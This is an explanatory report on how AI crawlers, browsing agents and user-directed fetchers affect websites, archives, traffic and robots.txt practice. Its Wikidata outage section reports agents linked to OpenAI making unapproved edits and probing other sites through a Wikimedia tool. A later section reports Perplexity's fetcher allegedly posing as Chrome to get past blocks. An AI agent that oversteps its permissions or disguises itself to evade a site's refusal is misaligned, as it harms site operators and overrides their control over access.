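A bank that refuses agents mostly affects its own customers, but archivists, researchers, privacy advocates and browser makers worry about the effect of thousands of sites refusing automated visitors at once. Many of them accept that the sites have good reasons. They object that defences against AI also stop harmless visitors, who could lose access to most of the web without anybody having decided to exclude them.

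### Archives and research crawlers

The best-documented case involves the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that has saved copies of web pages since 1996 and lets anyone read them through its Wayback Machine. When a newspaper blocks an AI company's crawler, the company might still collect the same articles from the Archive, so the newspaper blocks the Archive's crawler too. If the block works, the Archive can't save new articles, and historians and local reporters lose access to archived copies along with the AI company.

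In *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, Deck and Tameez (2026) counted news sites whose robots.txt files disallow at least one bot associated with the Archive. They found 241 in January and 382 in May, 342 of them local. A few owners account for much of the total. About 80% of the January sites belonged to USA Today Co., and by May the list included many papers from five of the seven largest local newspaper companies in the US.

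The increase since January is probably smaller than it looks, because the second count covered more bot names and some sites outside the original database. Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, also says it does not use one of the bot names in the count, so a site that disallows only that name has tried to block the Archive but has not done so.

Some publishers go beyond robots.txt. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reports that *The New York Times* blocks the Archive's crawlers outright because the Wayback Machine gives AI companies, among others, "unfettered access to Times content." *The Guardian* lets the crawler in but keeps its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public pages, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). This preserves a copy for future historians, but reporters can't easily use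 it today.

No publisher has confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company took its articles through the Archive. Graham calls the fear "unfounded" in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is*, and says the Archive limits and monitors heavy use. "Unfounded" is too strong. A reader noted in a comment under his statement that material from the Archive has already appeared in AI datasets, and that in January the Archive was inviting all crawlers through its robots.txt file. Publishers therefore have some reason to worry, but a company willing to scrape the Archive against its wishes could presumably scrape the newspaper too.

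Journalists are among the people who lose access. B.J. Mendelson edits a newsletter in a part of New York State with little local news, and relies on old articles from papers that have closed. Mendelson described this in a petition that more than 200 journalists signed. The Internet Archive reports that over 100 news articles a month draw on its copies. Graham recalls a *Times* researcher saying that the Wayback Machine held material the paper could not find in its own archives.

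The Archive also cites a Pew Research Center study that found 38% of web pages from 2013 had disappeared a decade later. The Archive's own analysis suggests that it holds copies of about 15% of the pages that vanished from Pew's sample. That figure indicates how useful the Archive is, but it doesn't measure the damage from the blocks. Most of the blocked articles are presumably still on the newspapers' own sites, so the damage will appear only when a paper closes or deletes its old pages. The Archive and two journalism organisations are trying to limit it by teaching newsrooms to preserve their own work, and aim to train 300 by the end of 2027, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026).

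These publishers feared that AI companies would copy articles in bulk to train models, and none was trying to stop browsing agents. Their case is still relevant to agents because a site that refuses all software it can't vet will block an archive's crawler, whether the rule was aimed at model training or at agents.

Evidence about other research is thinner. The blog rud.is (2026), written by someone who surveys what software runs on computers across the internet, describes growing friction whenever a scanning program does not look like a browser, but this is one person's experience. EFF (2026) also lists accessibility tools for people with disabilities among the uses at risk, but gives no example of a site that has blocked one.

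### Visitors who don't want to give a name

Mozilla (2026) describes how the same defences affect ordinary people. Sites used to tell people from bots partly by their IP addresses and by small technical differences between browsers. Advertisers used the same details to track people, so browsers that protect privacy began to hide them. As a result, people who protect their privacy more carefully look more like bots. Sites could fall back on CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as picking out traffic lights or reading distorted letters, but AI now solves these faster and more reliably than people do. Many sites therefore ask for an email address or a login, or tell visitors to turn off their VPN, a service that hides their IP address.

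Browsing agents make this worse. A site's operator may want to admit an agent buying one dehumidifier for one person, but stop a program testing thousands of stolen passwords. If the operator can't tell them apart, it may block both, along with some people whose browsing looks similar.

Users now meet more CAPTCHAs, login demands and block pages than ever, according to Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era*. Mozilla gives no figures, and it makes a browser whose users run into these checks. Anyone who has shopped through a VPN will find the claim believable, but Mozilla doesn't separate the trouble caused by agents from that caused by older kinds of abuse.

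Legislators may add to the pressure on anonymous visitors. New York's legislature has passed a bill against "stealth crawlers" that would require companies to disclose when their unnamed bots visit a news organisation's site, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* (2026). In July 2026, members of Congress introduced a federal bill against bots that conceal their identity. The Internet Archive (2026) warned in August that the New York bill could eliminate good bots along with bad ones. At that time, the governor had not yet decided whether to sign it.

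EFF asked the governor to veto the bill. Its own privacy tool, Privacy Badger, crawls sites anonymously to find hidden trackers, and a site that recognised the crawler could hide them. EFF also cites Facebook, which shut down the accounts of researchers who were using automated tools to study misinformation there. Facebook was using its control over access against people investigating it, though the dispute wasn't about AI. EFF's other argument, that unmasking crawlers won't relieve overloaded servers, is weaker. Identifying a crawler doesn't reduce the load by itself, but it lets a site ask the operator to slow down.

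### How an optional pass could become compulsory

In June 2026 Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and other companies announced work on a scheme called PACT, in which a browser would present an anonymous token to show that its user is staying within a site's limits. The tokens are supposed to spare people from having to identify themselves. The author of rud.is accepts most of the cryptography but predicts that the tokens will gradually become compulsory, through what the blog calls a ratchet:

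1. A visitor with a token skips the CAPTCHA. Tokens are optional, and everyone who uses one is better off.
2. As more people carry tokens, a visitor without one looks more likely to be a bot.
3. Each site responds sensibly by checking visitors without tokens a little more strictly.
4. After enough sites have done this, a visitor without a token can hardly get in anywhere, although no site and no standard ever required one.

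Visitors with nobody to vouch for them would lose access. The blog mentions people using old hardware or unusual browsers, users of Tor (a network that hides where a visitor is connecting from), and crawlers run by archives and researchers. It calls for a firm commitment that sites will never penalise a visitor for lacking a token.

Mozilla's design partly addresses this concern. A visitor without a token could still solve a CAPTCHA, open an account or log in through another service, so nobody would be worse off than today. But Mozilla also says that CAPTCHAs no longer work. If sites dropped them, visitors without tokens would need an account with the site or another service, which the tokens were meant to avoid. The ratchet is still only a prediction, since PACT was an unfinished design when both posts appeared. It is plausible because it would only take site owners who each want fewer bots.

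### Who can afford to be on the list

Allowlists could shut out small organisations more directly. EFF's argument begins with Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that lets a site verify which company runs a bot. A site that can do this reliably can block every operator it hasn't approved, and can then charge for approval. A large AI company will pay, but an archive, a university or a start-up often can't.

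A new search engine would have a particularly hard time because it must index a large part of the web before anyone will use it, and until then it has no visitors to send to sites. If it also had no money for a licence, it could not get onto an allowlist like *The Atlantic*'s. According to Deck, Known Agents tracks over 2,000 AI-related bots, far more than even *The Wall Street Journal* allows. Allowlists are still rare, though. A few famous publications would block a start-up today, but the web would become as closed as EFF describes only if many more sites did the same.

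Small publishers could lose as well. Hogg and Hwang (2025), in *Cloudflare’s Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper*, expect large publishers to sell licences to AI companies while sites too small to negotiate disappear from the data that future systems use. They quote the executive director of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a large, free collection of web pages, who warned that removing content from such archives could "kill the open web". Researchers and small companies use Common Crawl because they can't afford to crawl the web themselves. Hogg and Hwang's warning is still a forecast, because they don't report how many sites have left Common Crawl or which research has suffered.

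Lee and Becker reply, in effect, that the open web already favours big companies. Sites admit established companies' crawlers so that they appear in search results, and the same crawlers also collect training data that a newcomer may struggle to get. They think this tempts newcomers to disguise their bots. This is a good argument against leaving everything as it was, but it doesn't help a start-up that can't get onto an allowlist.

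### Whether Cloudflare should decide which bots are legitimate

Few site owners have time to assess 2,000 bots, so they turn on a setting and let their CDN decide. Because so many sites rely on Cloudflare, Hogg and Hwang argue that the company's private policies become rules for much of the internet. They object that Cloudflare can change its list of blocked AI bots at any time, with little outside scrutiny. Cloudflare also wants to handle payments between sites and AI companies, and Hogg and Hwang fear that it might add a rival of one of its business partners to the list, though they don't name a case where this has happened. They also say that 82% of the web uses Cloudflare to detect bots, but they seem to have confused its share of the market for protection software with its share of all websites.

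Cloudflare's approval process strengthens the objection. Operators must apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes inactive bots until their traffic returns, according to Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*. A university project that crawls for two weeks a year might not send enough traffic to qualify. Lee and Becker say that Cloudflare is making the process more open, but also that bots which reproduce pages in full cannot have "Verified" status. Taken literally, this would rule out a web archive, and their list of eleven kinds of bot has no separate entry for archives or academic research. The Archive already works with Cloudflare to monitor bots on the Archive's site, and Cloudflare may well make exceptions, but an archive that needs one depends on the company's goodwill.

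Cloudflare's first answer is that its customers remain in charge, since any of them can change the settings. Customers do control some choices, such as whether to admit search crawlers while blocking training crawlers. But Cloudflare judges once whether a particular bot is honest, and that judgement affects every site that relies on it. Lee and Becker present this as an advantage, calling the loss of trusted status across so many domains "a deterrent with teeth". It should deter a dishonest AI company, but it also makes a mistake by Cloudflare very damaging to an honest bot.

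Cloudflare also argues that the web will close faster if nobody builds better controls. It predicts that sites that can't manage bots will require an account to read anything, stop offering a few free articles a month, or leave the web and sell their content directly to AI companies. Hogg and Hwang note that Cloudflare gave a similar warning in 2024. They think its one-click blocking brings about the closure it warned of, but both they and Cloudflare are predicting how thousands of publishers will behave.

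Cloudflare concedes much of the argument that optional checks become mandatory, writing that tools for proving something about a visitor can turn into tools for requiring that proof. It also writes that a check on the visitor's device could exclude people with older ones. As a test, it proposes that anyone, anywhere, should be able to build their own device and browser, use any operating system, and still reach the web. If approval from particular manufacturers became the only way in, it writes, "we should stop". This is a good test for browsers, but a scheme could pass it and still shut out every unapproved research crawler. If a scheme failed the test, nobody outside the companies involved could make them stop.

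Under Lee and Becker's plan, a request would carry the name of the company behind an agent even after passing through several intermediaries. They also admit that the trust this creates may not extend "beyond the users who can afford to be identifiable". OpenAI can accept being identified because its name helps it get in, but a dissident can't, nor can a researcher whose subject would rather not be studied. Lee and Becker say that small sources of traffic need privacy, and suggest limiting the number of requests per visitor without asking who the visitor is.

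The critics don't agree on an alternative. Hogg and Hwang want an open standard that would let sites state in robots.txt which uses of their pages they accept. EFF opposes work on such signals at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), because some countries might make them legally binding, which would give publishers a veto over lawful crawling. The IETF draft *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) suggests letting a bot prove that it belongs to an accepted group without revealing which member it is. That might protect a researcher whom Facebook wants to block, if whoever runs the group admits researchers.

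## How much traffic agents make and what it costs websites

In the dispute over access, Becker points out that sites planned their capacity around human limits, while Pattison and colleagues reply that training crawlers cause most of the strain. The counts published so far mostly support Pattison and colleagues. User-directed fetches and browsing agents together seem to make 1–2% of page views, and crawlers make several times as many. But these counts miss many agents that run in a person's own browser, and a page view can cost a site almost nothing or quite a lot.

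### Why published shares run from 4% to 57%

Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* reports that bots make 34% of page views on more than 5,000 sites and that 29% of that bot traffic is AI-related, which works out to about 10% of all page views. The data company 51Degrees puts the share at 13%, as Benjamin reports in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (2026).

Cloudflare's much larger figure of 57.5% covers bots of every kind. It is a share of requests for HTML, the document that a browser loads first when it opens a page, not of "all HTTP requests", as *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* describes it. PPC Land gives 57.4% for the seven days to 5 June 2026. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* notes that this measure leaves out video streaming, mobile apps, email and total bandwidth. Cloudflare's 2025 average for AI bots alone was 4.2%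 of HTML requests, according to Belson's *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review*. Belson counts Googlebot separately, at 4.5%, because it crawls for both search and AI training.

| Count | Visitors included | Unit | Sites and period | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known Agents | All bots it can identify | Page views | 5,000+ sites, 90 days in late 2026 | 34% |
| Known Agents | AI bots only | Page views | The same | About 10% |
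| 51Degrees, via Benjamin | AI bots, with Bing's but without Googlebot | Sessions | Over 3 billion visits, year to May 2026 | 13% |
| Cloudflare, via PPC Land | All bots | HTML requests | Cloudflare's network, week to 5 June 2026 | 57.4% |
| Cloudflare, via Belson | AI bots without Googlebot | HTML requests | Cloudflare's network, 2025 | 4.2% |

A crawler's measured share of traffic can vary widely with the unit counted. Suppose 60 people each open one page of the dehumidifier review site, and each browser then makes 50 more requests for images and scripts. A crawler reads 40 pages and takes only the text. The crawler accounts for 40% of page views but 1.3% of requests. If the site logs the crawler's whole visit as one session, it accounts for less than 2% of sessions.

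The sites differ too. The 5,000 sites are ones that use Known Agents' tracking tools, and the company states that they "are not a random sample", although Deck described them as randomly selected. The company also gives each site equal weight, so a hobby blog with a few dozen readers counts as much as a national newspaper. Crawlers visit even sites with few readers, so equal weighting probably raises the bot share.

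Even for a single company, counts can differ more than tenfold. OpenAI's bots make 3.6% of the bot traffic that Known Agents records, or about 1.2% of all page views, but 51Degrees finds them in only 0.09% of sessions. Differences in sample, unit and period seem more likely to explain the gap than Benjamin's suggestion that OpenAI may already have scraped most of the open web by May 2025. That could explain a low count, but not why Known Agents records so much more.

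Bots that pose as people are the hardest to count. Known Agents removes only the bots it can identify, so it counts a scraper that claims to be Chrome as a human reader. 51Degrees may also mistake bots for people when outside firms use them to scrape pages for AI companies. Iowa State University's *Invasion of the Bot Traffic* explains that statistics software has trouble detecting disguised bots, and that some bots also keep changing their IP address. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, recorded a jump in visits in May and June 2025 but attributed much of it to bots after improving its bot detection, according to heise online's *Wikipedia*.

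Reading a trend into these numbers is therefore risky. Known Agents' *2025 Year In Review* put bots at about 40% of visits, compared with 34% in late 2026, but the company's set of sites changed in between, so the bots' share may not have declined at all. In Cloudflare's data, bots were ahead of people before most of the growth in AI traffic, though VPNCentral calls their lead a major shift. In Belson's figures, bots other than AI bots and Googlebot made half of HTML requests at the start of 2025, seven percentage points more than people did. They led by 25 points in the first days of June 2025. A year later, bots of all kinds led by only about 15.

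### How much comes from fetches and browsing agents

According to Known Agents, training crawlers make about 5.1% of page views on shopping sites and AI search crawlers make 5.4%. User-directed fetches, including some by coding assistants, make 1.1%, and browsing agents that identify themselves make 0.1%. If the dehumidifier shop has 100,000 page views a month, about 100 come from these browsing agents. An average agent session covers 15 pages, so that is roughly seven visits a month. User-directed fetches are most common on reference sites, where they make 1.9% of page views. Browsing agents make no more than 0.2% of page views on any type of site.

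Fetches, the requests prompted by users' questions, rose sharply on Cloudflare's network during 2025. Belson reports the increase as more than 15-fold in a heading and more than 21-fold in the text below it. Visits from ChatGPT-User followed a weekly rhythm and dipped between June and August, when many students and office workers were away, as one would expect if people's questions were driving the traffic. But the growth started from very little, and at the peak, requests from training crawlers outnumbered fetches 32 to 1.

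Estimates of fetches' current share of AI bot traffic vary widely. By the middle of 2025, fetches made up about a fifth of the AI bot traffic seen by Fastly, another CDN, according to Chen and colleagues. Cloudflare's 2026 breakdown, reproduced in *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*, attributes 51.8% of crawling to training, 36.6% to crawlers with mixed purposes and 8.6% to search. The remaining 3% covers everything else, including fetches. Excluding the mixed-purpose crawlers raises the maximum share for fetches to just under 5%. The Known Agents figures for shopping sites imply about 9%. OpenAI's fetcher makes 72% of the fetches Known Agents counts, so a particular site's share depends heavily on what ChatGPT's users ask about.

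Estimates of browsing agents' share of traffic are more consistent. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports that HUMAN Security, a bot-protection company, put them at 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in 2025. The newer Known Agents figures work out to about 1% on shopping sites.

The Known Agents figure is a minimum, because it excludes agents that identify themselves as Chrome, as Comet does. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many it misses. But even if only one agent in ten identified itself, browsing agents would make about 1% of page views on shopping sites, a fifth of what training crawlers make. That share could change quickly. The average number of pages per agent session more than doubled within 90 days, and OpenAI's dots, launched in September 2026, already account for 12% of the browsing that Known Agents can identify.

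### Why bots cost more than their share suggests

Like a CDN, Wikimedia keeps copies of recently requested pages (a cache) in data centres around the world. If nobody in a region has opened an article for a while, the next request for it goes to a main data centre, where servers look up the page and send it back. The regional centre then stores a copy for later readers.

People tend to read about the same things at the same time, so the cache can answer most of their requests. A crawler collecting training data requests everything, including pages nobody has opened in months, such as articles on small villages. A much larger share of its requests therefore reaches the main servers, and other visitors rarely need the copies it leaves in the cache.

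Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), who work at the Wikimedia Foundation, measured this effect there in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*. They noticed that only a fraction of the requests reaching the foundation's main data centres, which are expensive to serve, came from software that ran JavaScript, as browsers normally do. They found that bots made at least 65% of this expensive traffic but only about 35% of page views. Dividing each group's share of expensive traffic by its share of page views gives 1.86 for bots and 0.54 for people, so a bot's page view produced about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as a person's. The ratio is rough because the 65% also covers requests to services that don't appear in page views.

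This evidence is mainly about crawlers, since browsing agents run scripts and a check for JavaScript would probably class them as people.

The bandwidth Wikimedia used for multimedia grew by 50% between January 2024 and April 2025, largely because bots were copying Wikimedia Commons, a free library of 144 million images, videos and other files. Bots had already used up much of Wikimedia's spare capacity when Jimmy Carter died in December 2024. His English Wikipedia article received 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers could handle. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, which doubled normal network traffic and filled some of Wikimedia's internet connections for about an hour.

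Human traffic can also make caching ineffective. According to slides by the Wikimedia Foundation, after a major event such as the announcement of Pope Leo XIV in May 2025, readers rush to one article while editors keep changing it, and each edit makes the stored copies out of date. These surges are temporary, but Mueller and colleagues describe crawlers as a constant disruption for the engineers who have to block them. Mueller and colleagues don't estimate what that work or the extra bandwidth costs.

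Other free collections face similar pressure. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) describes aggressive crawlers straining open-source software projects such as SourceHut, a site where programmers share code. Caching does little for such a site, because it may have a separate page for every past version of every file. Some companies have sued over crawling, but lawsuits are impractical for these projects, according to Techdirt. Fines Schlumberger (2026), in *L'enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l'IA*, raises the same concern about web archives and open repositories of scientific work. Wikimedia's measurements remain more useful as evidence, because they separate bots' share of visits from their share of the load.

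### The Wikidata outage of May 2026

Agents themselves may have overloaded the query service for Wikidata, Wikimedia's free database of facts. Anyone can use the service to ask questions such as which bridges in France date from before 1800. The server has to work out each new answer, so a cache of finished pages is little help.

In October 2026, Wikimedia announced that agents it linked to OpenAI had crawled millions of its pages and sent millions of automated requests. The agents had also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to its query service, according to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026). The foundation said this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026). During the outage, half of the queries from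 outside Wikimedia timed out, and six servers served data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

Wikimedia was right to say only that the agents may have contributed, because the query service was already having problems. In April, several heavy users strained it for five days, and staff had to intervene after automatic defences failed, according to a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public bug tracker. On 7 May, engineers investigating new delays first blamed a group of scrapers. After they limited the scrapers' requests, fewer queries timed out, but the servers kept falling further behind on updates, according to the Phabricator report *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026). Something besides the scrapers was probably also slowing the updates.

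Some of these agents also edited Wikimedia's projects without the approval that bots need, and others tried to use its note-taking tool to reach other websites. Holt (2026), in *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*, quotes the foundation's concern about "'rogue' AI agents". The agents' activity was unlike an ordinary errand, such as finding a quiet dehumidifier, which won't set off hundreds of thousands of database queries.

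But an agent looking for that dehumidifier may filter by noise level, check the stock and fill a basket, and the shop's server has to prepare each of those pages for one visitor. A crawler that reads every product description makes more requests, but the shop can answer many of them with stored copies. An agent's 15 pages may therefore take more server work than 15 of the crawler's, though no one has published measurements that settle this for shops.

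### Different remedies for crawlers and agents

Wikimedia offers Wikipedia's text in large files called dumps, and asks heavy users, such as companies collecting training data, to download those instead of opening articles one by one. A commenter on Mueller and colleagues' article, HaeB, objected that Wikimedia had offered no such dump of the files on Commons for over a decade. The foundation's rules at the time also asked bots to download media at no more than 25 megabits per second, or about 270 gigabytes a day. Assuming for illustration that the 144 million files averaged three megabytes each, a full copy would take more than four years at that rate, so it isn't surprising that some companies ignored the limit.

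A dump of Commons would solve only part of the problem. Mueller replied that bots also scrape material that Wikimedia already offers in bulk, because their operators prefer one tool that works on every site. Wikimedia also sells high-volume access and has signed deals with Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. *Mining the commons* (Khattar and Kostakis, 2026) notes that these deals can be read narrowly as a way to recover costs. Paid access works for a few large companies with continuing needs, but it doesn't stop a scraper that hides its identity.

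Offering bulk data files and blocking training crawlers do little for a shop whose extra load comes from agents. A file from last week doesn't show whether a dehumidifier is in stock today, and blocking training crawlers doesn't reduce agents' requests. The shop could give agents a simple feed of prices and stock levels, so that its server doesn't have to build full pages for them. It could also store the results of common searches for a minute or two, so that a hundred agents running the same search would add little more load than one.

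Review sites need less help handling fetches, since a popular review is usually cached. AI companies also reduce the load when they use one copy of a page to answer several users. But a busy site can't rely on these companies to limit their requests, because Chen and colleagues found no service that waited when a server signaled it to.

The other obvious remedy, a limit on requests per visitor, is hard to set when many customers use the same company's agent. If Muse is shopping for a thousand people from Meta's addresses, a limit suited to one person will block nearly all of them, while one high enough to serve them all will not stop a runaway agent.

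## Whether an agent fetching a page for a user must obey robots.txt

A site owner who can't find a workable rate limit can ask AI companies' fetchers to stay away altogether. Asking ChatGPT-User, the program that looks up pages for ChatGPT's users, takes two lines in robots.txt. OpenAI says it may not have to comply, because a person asked for the page, while Anthropic says its own fetcher does comply. Chen and colleagues point out that the standard has no rule for fetches that a user triggers, so it doesn't settle the matter.

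### Part browser, part crawler

A user-directed fetch starts the way a browser visit does, with a person who wants something and a program that requests a page within seconds. Nobody expects Safari to check robots.txt before it opens a link, and a rule meant for crawlers can have absurd results if an agent follows it. For instance, the dehumidifier shop's file bars every bot it doesn't name from the checkout, presumably because the owner wanted to keep search engines out of half-finished orders. A browsing agent that obeyed that rule could add items to a basket but couldn't pay for them.

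The fetched page then goes to an AI company's software instead of a reader's screen, which is more like crawling and, Chen and colleagues write, "arguably brings it under robots.txt". Often the user hasn't chosen the page either, as when someone asks ChatGPT which dehumidifier is quietest instead of pasting in the review's address. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of ChatGPT and Claude in which a single question could set off 10 to 40 fetches. OpenAI's argument that a person initiated the visit is much stronger when the user supplied the address than when the user only asked a question.

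The disagreement also depends on what robots.txt is for. If it is still meant to protect servers from overload, as Koster intended, one extra request on behalf of one reader does little harm. But many publishers now use the file to tell AI companies what they may do with articles. When a summary replaces a visit, these publishers lose just as much whether a scheduled crawler or an agent answering a user's question fetched the page.

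### Five companies' rules

The large AI companies have given site owners different answers:

| Company | Fetcher's name | Stated rule for fetches that a user starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | robots.txt "may not apply" |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Obeys robots.txt, with no exemption for users' requests |
| Google | Google-Agent, among others | Generally ignores robots.txt |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Generally ignores robots.txt |
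| xAI | None published | None published |

In their guides for site owners, Google and Perplexity give the same reason as OpenAI: a user requested the page. OpenAI's documentation used to include a commitment that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt, but the company removed that commitment, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

Few owners of business sites block fetchers. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the robots.txt files of 569 software and finance start-ups in October 2026. Only five blocked a fetcher that acts on users' requests, and 467 named no AI bots. Start-ups want people to find them, so publishers may well set different rules.

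### How three companies' fetchers behaved

Between September and November 2026, Chen and colleagues tested how fetchers behave. They ran two websites with the same content, one behind Cloudflare and one without a CDN, to check that the CDN wasn't causing the results. Each test page contained unguessable codes. The researchers gave an AI service the page's address and asked for one of the codes, so a correct answer proved that the service had read the page. The server's log recorded when the service fetched it. To find out whether a service kept copies, they later asked for a different code from the same page. If the service answered correctly without requesting the page again, it must have stored it.

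They tested the developer APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and typed questions into ten consumer apps by hand. They mostly left Google's API out of these tests because it failed too often on their pages.

Only Anthropic's fetcher requested robots.txt. It made 99.9% of its page requests within an hour after reading the file. The researchers saw no robots.txt requests from ChatGPT-User and none they could attribute to xAI, and conclude that OpenAI and xAI "do not honor robots.txt".

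The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Both test sites had a robots.txt file that allowed every bot to read every page, so no fetcher could have broken a rule. For OpenAI, the inference is still reasonable, since a fetcher that never reads the file is unlikely to follow it, and OpenAI itself says as much. The inference is weaker for xAI, because the researchers recognised its visits by a tag in each test page's address and couldn't add a tag to the address of robots.txt. If xAI had requested the file while identifying itself as a browser, they would not have known. Anthropic's fetcher did read the file, but since the file banned nothing, the test doesn't show whether the fetcher would obey a ban.

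The results for the consumer apps were similar but less clear-cut. Of the ten apps, one requested robots.txt before its first page, five did not, and two never fetched a page. The results for the other two were ambiguous. Claude was one of them, because its fetcher keeps a copy of the file for about an hour and had read it 51 minutes earlier during another test. A site owner who adds a rule may therefore have to wait about an hour before Claude follows it.

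The fetchers also differed in how many requests they sent when a page failed to load. When the server reported an internal error, Anthropic sent one request, OpenAI sent three to eight, and xAI sent five to seven that overlapped. xAI sent at least four even when the server replied that the page didn't exist, though retrying was pointless. It sent 57 to 77 when caught in an endless chain of redirects. xAI's 8,286 requests in the study came from 7,774 different IP addresses, so a site could hardly have stopped them by blocking addresses.

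### Stored copies

The comparison with a browser is weakest for storage, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reuse a page fetched for one customer to answer another. Among the consumer apps tested, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat always did this, Grok did it in two of three trials, and Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI never did.

A company that uses a page fetched for one user to answer another user's question is running something closer to a small search index than to a browser, even if users' questions decide what goes into it. Safari, for example, does not show a page one person opened to anyone else. A site paid for each fetch would also earn nothing from answers that reuse the copy.

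Stored copies also go out of date. When Chen and colleagues changed a test page, OpenAI's answers began to include the change after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave the old version for a day or more. The researchers also asked the assistants for public figures that constantly rise, such as the number of the latest post on a discussion site. Google's answers were almost always current, while OpenAI's were typically about an hour old, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. An assistant could therefore tell a user in the evening that a shop has dehumidifiers in stock when it sold out that morning.

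Sites have a standard way to prevent this, a line called Cache-Control that a server sends with a page to set how long anyone may reuse it. Chen and colleagues tried 19 settings, and none made any difference to OpenAI or xAI. Anthropic ignored them too until mid-October, when it began to fetch test pages marked "no-store" again for every question. Even then, when a public page had the same marking, it often answered from a copy more than ten days old.

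Errors can last just as long. After the researchers repaired a broken page, Anthropic kept reporting it as broken until the test ended about 11 hours later. OpenAI sometimes requested the repaired page but still described the old error. A site owner who sees ChatGPT-User in the log therefore can't assume that the user's answer came from the current page.

These results suggest a problem for robots.txt even when a company obeys it. When a site owner adds a rule against Claude-User, Anthropic may already hold copies of the site's pages. Chen and colleagues never changed their robots.txt, so they could not tell whether adding a rule would also stop a service from answering with copies it had already stored.

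### Crawlers that skip the file, and the accusation against Perplexity

Crawlers, which the standard plainly covers, don't reliably follow it either. In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues put a series of robots.txt files on sites they controlled and spent 40 days tracking 130 bots that identified themselves. Bots complied less often with stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Bots whose operators want to avoid detection don't usually identify themselves, so compliance across all bots is probably lower. Even if everyone agreed that the standard covers user-directed fetches, many agents might still ignore it when fetching pages for users.

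Cloudflare made the best-known accusation of this kind in August 2025. It had registered new domains that no search engine had indexed and used robots.txt to forbid all bots. When its employees asked Perplexity about these sites, Perplexity described what was on them. Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's named bots, requests arrived from unlisted IP addresses with a user-agent string for Chrome on a Mac. It counted three to six million such requests a day across its network and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

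Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had misunderstood how assistants work. It said it fetched pages because users asked about them and did not store them to train models. It also said that most of the disguised traffic came from other customers of BrowserBase, which rents out cloud browsers, and that Perplexity's share was under 45,000 requests a day.

Perplexity's reply is a serious objection to Cloudflare's count. Perplexity is also right that the experiment did not show crawling in the usual sense, since the users who asked were Cloudflare's employees. But the reply doesn't explain why a fetcher would change its name after a site had refused it. A company can believe that robots.txt doesn't apply to its users' requests and still accept that a site may block its fetcher. Getting past a block is harder to defend than ignoring robots.txt, and the fact that a user asked for the page doesn't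 justify it.

Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT and reported that ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped when the file disallowed it. That result now looks dated. A year later, Chen and colleagues saw no request for the file from the same fetcher, which fits the change in OpenAI's documentation. Site owners who relied on the earlier behaviour had no say in the change.

### Separating access from use

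Site owners have a further difficulty, because robots.txt has rules only for who may request which pages. A publisher may be happy for an assistant to quote a review but not for a company to train a model on it. Since early 2025, a working group at the IETF called AI Preferences has been drafting a way to say this. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define the terms, and a second draft explains where a site should put them. An early version by Illyes and Thomson (2025), in *AI Preference Attachment*, has this example:

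```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

The first two lines allow every crawler to fetch every page. The owner uses the third to ask crawlers not to train AI on what they collect.

The group has made the least progress on the category that matters most for user-directed fetches. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, reports that it has nearly agreed on a definition of training and has provisionally settled most of a definition of search. It is still arguing about a third category, which participants have called "AI use", "inference" and "grounding". Grounding means giving a model a page to base its answer on, as a user-directed fetch does. The group had hoped to have both drafts ready as proposed standards by August 2026, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*.

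Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI meanwhile announced support in October 2026 for a simpler signal about training alone. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, gives an example from the proposal, by Anthropic's Kevin Kelley:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The name in the first line refers to a use rather than a bot, so the owner can refuse training on everything except the press kit without listing every company's crawler. The crawlers may still request the pages, and an assistant may still fetch them to answer a question.

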